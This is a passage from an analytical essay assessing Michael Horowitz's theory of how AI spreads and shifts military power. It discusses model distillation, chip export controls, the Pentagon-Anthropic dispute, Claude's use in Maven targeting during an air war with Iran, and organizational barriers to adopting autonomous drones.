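This argument applies only partly to AI. A copied model performs exactly as well as the original because it is the same file, and the tacit knowledge of the people who trained it matters only for building the next one. But connecting a model to radars, radios and missiles is the kind of work the Gillis describe. Horowitz acknowledged this in 2018, when he listed complexity and systems integration among the reasons military AI might be hard to copy. Models will probably spread quickly and the weapons that contain them slowly, an outcome neither of his scenarios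 quite describes. AI that is good at finding software defects should weaken the integration barrier over time.

### Copying models in 2025 and 2026

Models have spread quickly so far. The best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are Chinese and trail the American leaders by some months. Elbaum (2026), in *The Pentagon's AI Edge Is Being Distilled Away*, cites figures from the Arena leaderboard, where the gap between the top American and Chinese models fell from 17 percent in 2023 to 2.7 percent. Arena ranks models by which answers people prefer, so the gap could be larger on difficult military or scientific work.

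Elbaum attributes much of the catching up to distillation, which means training a "student" model on the answers of a stronger "teacher". The follower needs only the teacher's output, so the method works even when the company that owns the teacher keeps the model secret. His example is a 2023 Stanford project that produced a capable model for $600, compared with $82,000 to train Meta's Llama. The comparison overstates the saving, because the Stanford researchers started from Llama, which Meta had already paid to train, and trained it further on the answers of an OpenAI model.

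Governments can still slow rivals by limiting their access to computing power. The United States began banning exports of high-end chips to China in 2022, and Congress has been advancing a bill to restrict rivals' ability to make their own. Elbaum argues that these controls alone can no longer preserve the American lead, because distillation greatly reduces the data and computing power a follower needs. The controls still make it harder for a follower to train the underlying model.

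China could also restrict diffusion. Vivek Chilukuri of CNAS reports that Beijing has announced draft export controls that may signal a move away from open-weight models.

In Horowitz's scenarios, whether others can copy AI depends mostly on the technology and its market. But governments can also try to make a commercial technology more exclusive by controlling the chips or the models. A company can do the same by keeping its strongest model to itself. A rival cannot distil a model that it cannot query, so comparisons of public models could understate a lead in the laboratory. However, an unreleased model adds nothing to military power until an armed force uses it. Elbaum recommends that the Pentagon arrange a period of exclusive access before each public release, which would turn some of the laboratory lead into a military one.

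Leads in AI models have so far lasted only months, even though training costs are very high, which fits the dual-use scenario better. This does not confirm that military power is levelling out, because only a few countries have companies near the front, as Ding and Dafoe's argument about industrial depth would suggest.

### The Pentagon and Anthropic

Horowitz also claimed that governments can draw on private companies more easily when those companies have other markets for their technology. The US Department of Defense's dispute with Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, bears on this claim. The government accepted Anthropic's limits on use when it awarded the company a $200 million contract in July 2025, according to the University of Oxford's *Pentagon-Anthropic dispute reflects governance failures* (2026). In January 2026 the Pentagon changed its terms to require every contractor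 to make its models available for "all lawful purposes". Anthropic refused to permit mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Claude was then the only leading model on the military's classified networks, according to Fattahi's *Pentagon AI Integration and Anthropic* (2026).

On 27 February, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label usually given to companies with suspected ties to hostile governments. Duffy points out in *Anthropic's Standoff With the Pentagon Is a Test of U.S. Credibility* that the United States and Israel began bombing Iran hours later with the help of Anthropic's tools. OpenAI soon announced an agreement with the Pentagon.

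The courts have disagreed about the government's conduct. Gellis and Masnick (2026) report that a federal court in California ruled in August that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic. In September, an appeals court in Washington upheld the Pentagon's supply chain risk label on the company in a parallel case, with one judge dissenting (Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*). By then, 90 percent of the Pentagon's classified AI work had left Anthropic, the Pentagon's chief technology officer confirmed (Constantin, 2026, *Top Pentagon official dismisses viral AI warning from an Anthropic researcher*).

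Horowitz's claim is about half right, because a large civilian market makes a company's technology easier to obtain but also makes the company harder to command. The Pentagon got a leading model without developing one, and it replaced most of its use of that model within seven months because other American companies had models that were good enough. A government with only one capable supplier would have had a much worse choice. But Anthropic could afford to refuse a $200 million customer partly because it had so many others.

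### Would AGI give a lasting lead?

Horowitz's argument that leads are short assumes that followers can keep catching up. He set AGI aside in 2018, but said it could end the competition if whoever developed it first locked in economic or military leadership. He thought this unlikely because he doubted that AGI would arrive as a single event or that one country would get far enough ahead to lock in its lead before others caught up.

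He developed the argument with Lauren Kahn, a military AI researcher, in *The Cost of the AGI Delusion* (2025), an essay in Foreign Affairs. They wrote that nobody agrees on what AGI is, so a race towards it has no finish line. Electricity took more than a century to get from early experiments to power sockets in most homes, and no single country monopolized it. Nicolaus Otto, a German, invented the modern combustion engine in 1876, but Ford, an American company that was better at production, was the early leader in cars. Horowitz and Kahn therefore want the United States to treat the competition with China as a marathon and concentrate on adopting the AI that already exists. They note that China aims for widespread adoption across its industries by 2027.

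Part of the essay is out of date. It lists shallow reasoning among the weaknesses of the best models and describes GPT-5 as an ordinary advance, but the models of late 2026 are much better. The point about the finish line does not depend on those assessments. Progress has been fast, but there has been no single moment when AGI clearly arrived.

But a country could get a lasting lead even if the race has no finish line. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness* that once AI can do the work of AI researchers, a laboratory could run millions of copies of it to build better AI, which would do research faster still. This could compress a decade of progress in algorithms into a year or less. A lead of a year or two would then give a country as big a military advantage as the American-led coalition had in 1991, when it crushed an Iraqi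 army whose technology was decades behind.

The logic is sound if the acceleration is large enough. Suppose two countries' AI improves at the same constant percentage rate, and the follower is six months behind with half the leader's capability. If both double that rate and the follower stays six months behind, it will eventually have only a quarter of the leader's capability. If only the leader speeds up, the gap keeps growing. A fast follower in Horowitz's sense could therefore copy every advance within months and still fall further behind in capability.

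Aschenbrenner forecasts that ten years of progress will be compressed into one, but even if he is right, rivals may benefit as well as the leader. They can use AI, including copied models, for their own research, and they can imitate the leader's methods of acceleration unless the leader manages to hide them. The decisive comparison would be between the rates at which the leading American and Chinese laboratories' models are improving, including any they have not released.

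Even a growing lead in AI might not give a country control over a nuclear-armed rival. The political scientist James Fearon argues this in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection that Horowitz co-edited. An attacker would have to destroy all the rival's nuclear weapons at once or stop every missile, using a plan it had never tested in reality. The defender could respond with decoys, hidden launchers and other means of delivery. Fearon concludes that a state with a huge economic and conventional military advantage from AGI still could not safely invade such a rival. Karl Mueller, another contributor, adds that leaders act on what they believe, so a government that wrongly expected to lose its nuclear deterrent might attack first.

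## Whether armed forces can reorganize to use AI

Horowitz thinks that how armed forces use AI will matter more to military power than who has the best technology. In *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* he wrote that even if the United States, China and Russia all had similar basic AI within a decade, their power would depend on what they did with it. He expects this whether AI spreads quickly or slowly. If it spreads quickly, countries will have similar tools and differ mainly in how well they use them. If it spreads slowly, only a few great powers will have the tools, and a power that cannot reorganize will fall behind the others even if its engineers are just as good.

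His main examples are two wars that France lost. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The New Weapons of War, With Michael Horowitz*, an interview from November 2025, he said the Prussians beat France in 1870 because they had worked out how to use the railway, the rifle and the telegraph, along with open-order tactics, in which soldiers spread out instead of advancing in dense blocks. The Prussians had not invented any of the three technologies. In 1940 the Germans, the British and the French all had tanks, trucks, radios and aircraft that could support troops on the ground, but only the Germans had combined them into blitzkrieg.

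These cases show that reorganization can make a huge difference between opponents with similar technology, but not how often it does, because Horowitz chose them knowing who had won. France also made a disastrous mistake in 1940 by sending its best mobile forces into Belgium while the main German attack came through the Ardennes.

### Which uses of AI meet resistance

According to Horowitz, armed forces readily adopt AI that helps people do their existing jobs and resist AI that threatens high-status careers or the preferred mix of forces. Project Maven, his example of easy adoption, saves time for analysts of drone video and does not affect pilots' careers or the structure of each service.

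Replacing a few expensive crewed aircraft with swarms of cheap drones would be much harder, because it would change which jobs lead to the highest ranks. Fighter pilots dominate the US Air Force, which Horowitz described as hesitant to invest in drones. Battle-management software would also require new specialists, who would need opportunities for promotion. Horowitz cites Stephen Rosen, a scholar of military innovation, who found that new ways of fighting become established when armed forces promote the officers who are expert in them.

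Weaker armed forces may also resist reorganizing. Theo Farrell's research on the Irish Army after independence showed that armies often copy the form of more powerful ones even when that form doesn't suit them. A small country might therefore keep buying a few crewed jets because serious air forces are expected to have them.

Horowitz's example of resistance is the US Navy's handling of the X-47B, an experimental jet that could take off from and land on an aircraft carrier autonomously. The Navy could have developed it into a stealthy armed drone for heavily defended airspace. Instead it spent the money on the MQ-25, a drone that refuels crewed aircraft such as the F-35. Horowitz called this decision a possible "canary in the coal mine" if the United States falls behind in the coming decades.

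The decision fits his theory, since the Navy chose the drone that helps pilots over the one that might replace them. But a navy with no loyalty to its pilots could have made the same choice, because a tanker extends the range of every fighter on the ship and a stealthy combat drone was technically riskier. Horowitz does not rule out these explanations.

Horowitz repeats his warning about circular reasoning. If the only evidence that the Navy's culture was closed is that it turned down the X-47B, then its culture can't explain that decision. Citing Emily Goldman's work on the Ottoman Empire, he sees value in developing measures of cultural openness, but he does not rate the openness of the American, Chinese or Russian armed forces.

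### The leading power's risk

The strongest armed force has built its careers and equipment around the methods that made it strongest, so it has the most to lose from a new method. Its success also makes this problem harder to notice. Horowitz wrote that leading powers can believe they are ahead until their lack of imagination matters. He feared that the United States would repeat the Royal Navy's experience with the aircraft carrier by inventing a technology and then losing to others who used it better.

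However, the leading power can also fund the most experiments, and research spending is one of Horowitz's indicators of organizational capital. By that measure, the United States should be among the most adaptable countries. The theory gives good reasons to worry about the leading power but doesn't establish that it will fail to adapt.

In 2018 Horowitz argued that the American government should fund basic research in the civilian economy and leave the rest to the market, because he thought central planning tends to stifle innovation. But only the Pentagon, in his view, could decide which military uses of AI it needed and pay for their early development. Senior leaders would have to give sustained attention to adopting AI, and the services would have to recruit and promote people who understood algorithms. He considered the comparison between AI and the space race imprecise, but thought it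 could be useful if it got the government to act.

His main complaint was that American generals talked about AI and units experimented with it, but most of the money went elsewhere. The gap between rhetoric and spending has since narrowed. In the 2025 interview he said he had argued inside the Pentagon for ten times the funding of Replicator, a programme to field thousands of cheap autonomous drones, and that Congress had in some ways provided it. If his theory is right, the money won't be enough unless the armed forces also reorganize.

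### Eight barriers to autonomous drones

The most detailed recent evidence comes from Jake Steckler, a GovAI researcher and former US Army aviation officer. In *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* (2026), he cites Horowitz's theory and examines what slows adoption in practice, using autonomous drones as his case. He draws on his own service and on interviews with Pentagon officials, Ukrainian soldiers, defence companies and academics. He sorts the obstacles into eight groups and judges which ones the military would overcome in a total war with a rival such as China.

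| Barrier | Kind | Example | In a total war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical problems | Technical | Object detection is about 30 percent worse on small onboard computers than in the laboratory | Eases, but the hardest problems remain |
| Cultural inertia | Organizational | The Army treated drones as extra eyes for helicopter pilots | Persists at first, then gives way |
| Bureaucratic processes | Organizational | One office bought a drone and another bought its munition | Eases quickly |
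| Political obstacles | Political | Congress kept the Air Force from retiring an old drone | Among the first to fall |
| Industrial challenges | Industrial | Drone makers depend on Chinese batteries and rare earths | The worst shortages remain |
| Testing and evaluation | Technical and organizational | An uncrewed helicopter first flew in 2013 and won clearance in 2019 | Eases, down to a minimum of safety |
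| Integration | Mainly organizational | A warship captain put off an AI update during fighting in 2024 | Remains difficult |
| Human oversight | Organizational | Pilots in Afghanistan waited up to an hour for permission to fire | Eases only partly |

Four of the eight barriers are mainly organizational and a fifth is partly so, which supports Horowitz's emphasis on organization. But Steckler doesn't measure how much delay each barrier causes, so the count is weak evidence of their relative importance. He also chose drones because they are among the hardest cases, and software should be easier.

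His best example comes from his own experience. In Iraq in 2006 the Army paired drones with Apache attack helicopters, and the brigade's commander said that success rates rose from 80 percent to as much as 95 percent. From 2014 the Army paired Apaches with an ageing drone called the Shadow, but only as an aid to the helicopter pilots. In 2016 the general in charge of the Army's aviation centre argued against buying many more drones: "You get too big and you start taking away from manned platforms." Units began leaving their Shadows behind when they deployed. The Army still named Steckler's squadron its top aviation battalion in 2021, partly for its commitment to the pairing, and kept the programme until 2025.

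The general's remark comes close to stating the motive Horowitz describes. The Shadow was also poorly suited to working with Apaches, because it took too long to launch and couldn't fly in some weather that they could. The Army was slow to change and then slow to abandon a change that had failed. Horowitz's theory deals mostly with the first problem.

Replicator ran into similar trouble. It aimed to deliver thousands of drones by August 2025 but had delivered hundreds by then. The money came through the existing services, whose officers chose the aircraft. Most were Switchblades, which cost roughly $100,000 each, while most expendable drones in Ukraine cost less than $1,000.

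Ukraine's experience shows that organizational barriers can fall quickly when a country's survival is at stake. Its senior commanders at first looked down on cheap first-person-view drones, but demand from the front prevailed. The government cut testing from one or two years to as little as two weeks. Armed forces face much less pressure to change when a war is distant. American troops in Iraq waited years for vehicles that could survive roadside bombs, and Steckler writes that hundreds died because of the delays.

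The industrial barrier is a bigger problem for Horowitz's theory, which is about money and organization, because neither can quickly produce a part that only a rival makes. Steckler quotes a press report in which one manufacturer said that drones cost 100 times more to build in the United States, which restricts the use of Chinese components in weapons. Russia had the same problem in 1914, when the war cut off its imports of electrical parts.

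### Claude and Maven in the war with Iran

The American air campaign against Iran began on 28 February 2026 and is the largest test so far of AI in an American war. Central Command, which runs US operations in the Middle East, used Anthropic's Claude through the Maven Smart System, Palantir's targeting platform. Kane and Chaudhry report in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (2026) that the command used it to generate and prioritize about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. US forces carried out about 13,000 strikes in 38 days. Steckler reports that, according to an official at the agency that analyses satellite images, image recognition had raised the number of targets the military could process from fewer than 100 a day to 1,000, and Claude raised it to 5,000.

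This was mostly the easy kind of adoption. The same aircraft dropped bombs under the same chain of command, and the targeting staff did the same job much faster. The campaign averaged about 340 strikes a day, far below 5,000, so finding targets probably did not limit it. Aircraft, munitions, human approval or a lack of targets worth hitting may have limited it instead. Steckler also concludes that faster strikes have not changed how the United States fights.

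Maven complicates Horowitz's distinction between easy and hard uses. In 2018 it labelled video. By 2026 it was helping to plan a large air campaign, which is close to the battle management that he expected to require new careers and training. It gained functions one at a time over nine years, and no high-status group had to give anything up. Armed forces may be able to do more with AI without reorganizing than he thought, though they may also be missing most of the benefit.

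A cheap attack drone called LUCAS looks more like a new way of fighting. A tiny company won a $30 million contract for it in the summer of 2025, and the drone was in combat less than a year later. The United States, the world's leading military power, copied the design from Iran's Shahed. But LUCAS destroys itself on hitting its target, so it is more like a missile than a rival to the F-35, and pilots had little reason to object to it.

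### Faster bombing and the same result

John Arquilla, a defence analyst, argues that AI made no difference to the outcome in Iran because the United States used it for the wrong purpose, bombing the enemy's homeland. In *The Latest Chapter In American Military Muddling*, he writes that the Air Force has emphasized such campaigns since it became an independent service nearly 80 years ago, although they have seldom won a war by themselves. Bombing did not bring victory in Korea or Vietnam, and he thinks it failed again in Iran. Foreign Affairs' *Losing the War of the Future* (2026) reports that Iran fired more than 2,200 missiles and 4,400 drones and destroyed or damaged at least eight American aircraft. In June, Iran's government was still in place and had a stranglehold on the Strait of Hormuz.

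Arquilla also blames the pursuit of speed for civilian deaths. On the first day, a strike hit a school next to a Revolutionary Guard site, killing 150 people by his count and more than 175 by Steckler's. Arquilla attributes the strike to data that predated the school's opening and that nobody checked against recent satellite images. He calculates that 500 targets a day leaves less than three minutes for each. That figure assumes a single team considering one target at a time, so it understates the time available, but the danger he describes is real. Horowitz worries about it too. ChinaTalk's *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth*, an interview from March 2026, presents generals trusting their dashboards too much as a more serious risk than killer drones.

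Much of this supports Horowitz. An air force that adopts AI only to do more of what it already prefers mistakes its favourite method for its purpose, as the US Army did with body counts in Vietnam. Arquilla sees much more promise in using AI for logistics, maintenance and small drones that support troops.

But his argument also shows a limit of the theory, which covers military power but not whether leaders use it wisely. Even a perfectly reorganized air force might have failed to make Iran give in. So although the war is good evidence that processing more targets isn't enough to win, it is weak evidence about how AI affects the balance of power.

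### The Pentagon since 2025

Horowitz's recent verdicts on the Pentagon are mixed. Plumb and Horowitz (2025), in *Is the Pentagon Slowing Artificial Intelligence Adoption?*, describe a "scaling trap", in which trials succeed but never spread. They criticized the Pentagon for moving its chief AI office out of the senior leadership and into the research department, arguing that the services would conclude AI was still an experiment. They praise a programme to modernize the command centres that oversee American operations around the world, which had a usable product in eighteen months and deployed it globally six months later. They credit this to changing procedures along with the software. Radha Iyengar Plumb used to run the AI office, which led the programme, so they are not neutral judges.

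Three months later Horowitz gave the Pentagon a grade of C+ to B- for adopting new technology. He expected the F-35 to stay in service for now, with robotic wingmen flying alongside it. Steckler notes that these wingmen largely extend the existing way of fighting, whereas huge numbers of small drones would need new logistics, training and tactics. Under Horowitz's theory, the Pentagon would therefore probably adopt the wingmen before the small drones.

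The Pentagon has pushed much harder to adopt AI in 2026. Its January strategy created a board that can waive internal rules and required the department to adopt new frontier models within 30 days of release. ARI's *The Pentagon Needs AI Talent, but Can’t Attract & Keep It* says the department created more than 100,000 AI agents in the first five months of the year but neglected hiring. The Pentagon then missed its July deadline for demonstrating its priority projects. Kane and Chaudhry warn that without more trained people and better ways to evaluate models, adoption will stay limited to a few enthusiastic offices.

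Removing rules can also backfire. In May 2025 the Pentagon cut the staff of its weapons-testing office by nearly 74 percent. The cut should speed up purchases, but Kane and Chaudhry argue that operators learn to distrust a model and work around it if nobody has identified how it fails.

Diplomacy is moving more slowly than adoption. In *Military AI Adoption Is Outpacing Global Cooperation*, Horowitz and Kahn report that only 35 countries endorsed the final document of a February 2026 summit on military AI, compared with about 60 at each of the previous two. The United States and China did not endorse it. Horowitz and Kahn worry that armed forces are losing a chance to learn from each other's practice. In a 2025 interview on the podcast *Meidas Defense*, Horowitz discussed how drones, AI and other new technologies are transforming warfare, according to Perry World House's *Michael C. Horowitz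 Podcast Appearances*. He said that working out what was changing and how mattered more than whether to call the changes revolutionary.

### China and Russia

There is much less evidence about China's armed forces, and most of it concerns what they buy and plan. In 2018 Horowitz quoted the analyst Elsa Kania, who found that the Chinese military was funding a wide range of AI projects, some with private companies. Steckler cites reports that the military is training soldiers to corrupt an enemy's data and exploit weaknesses in its algorithms. That is a change in training, but it has more to do with defeating AI than using it. China also has a big industrial advantage because its companies make more than 80 percent of the world's commercial drones.

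Horowitz's indicators don't clearly favour China. The Communist Party has ruled since 1949 and China has not fought a major war since 1979, so its armed forces are not young in his sense. He said in the Council on Foreign Relations interview that China was investing in every kind of military capability. This includes carriers and advanced fighters, so China is also creating officers who might later resist replacing those weapons.

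He also argues that autocracies have a stronger incentive to hand decisions to machines, because they don't trust their own people. That could make some kinds of adoption easier for China. It could also make adoption harder, if leaders who distrust their officers are equally unwilling to trust software they cannot check.

Russia has had to adapt during a war. *Constraint Breeds Lethality*, an article from the US Army War College, argues that limits on what Russia could afford pushed it towards cheap weapons that it could field quickly. One Russian reconnaissance drone, which forms a system with the Lancet attack drone, now detects, identifies and tracks targets automatically. The article adds that scarcity can weaken an armed force by cutting it off from critical technology or talent.

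None of this shows whether Chinese units use AI better than American ones. Researchers could compare the two militaries more fairly by tracking whether officers who specialize in drones and AI reach senior command. Horowitz's theory implies that such promotions should matter, and researchers could observe them before a war.
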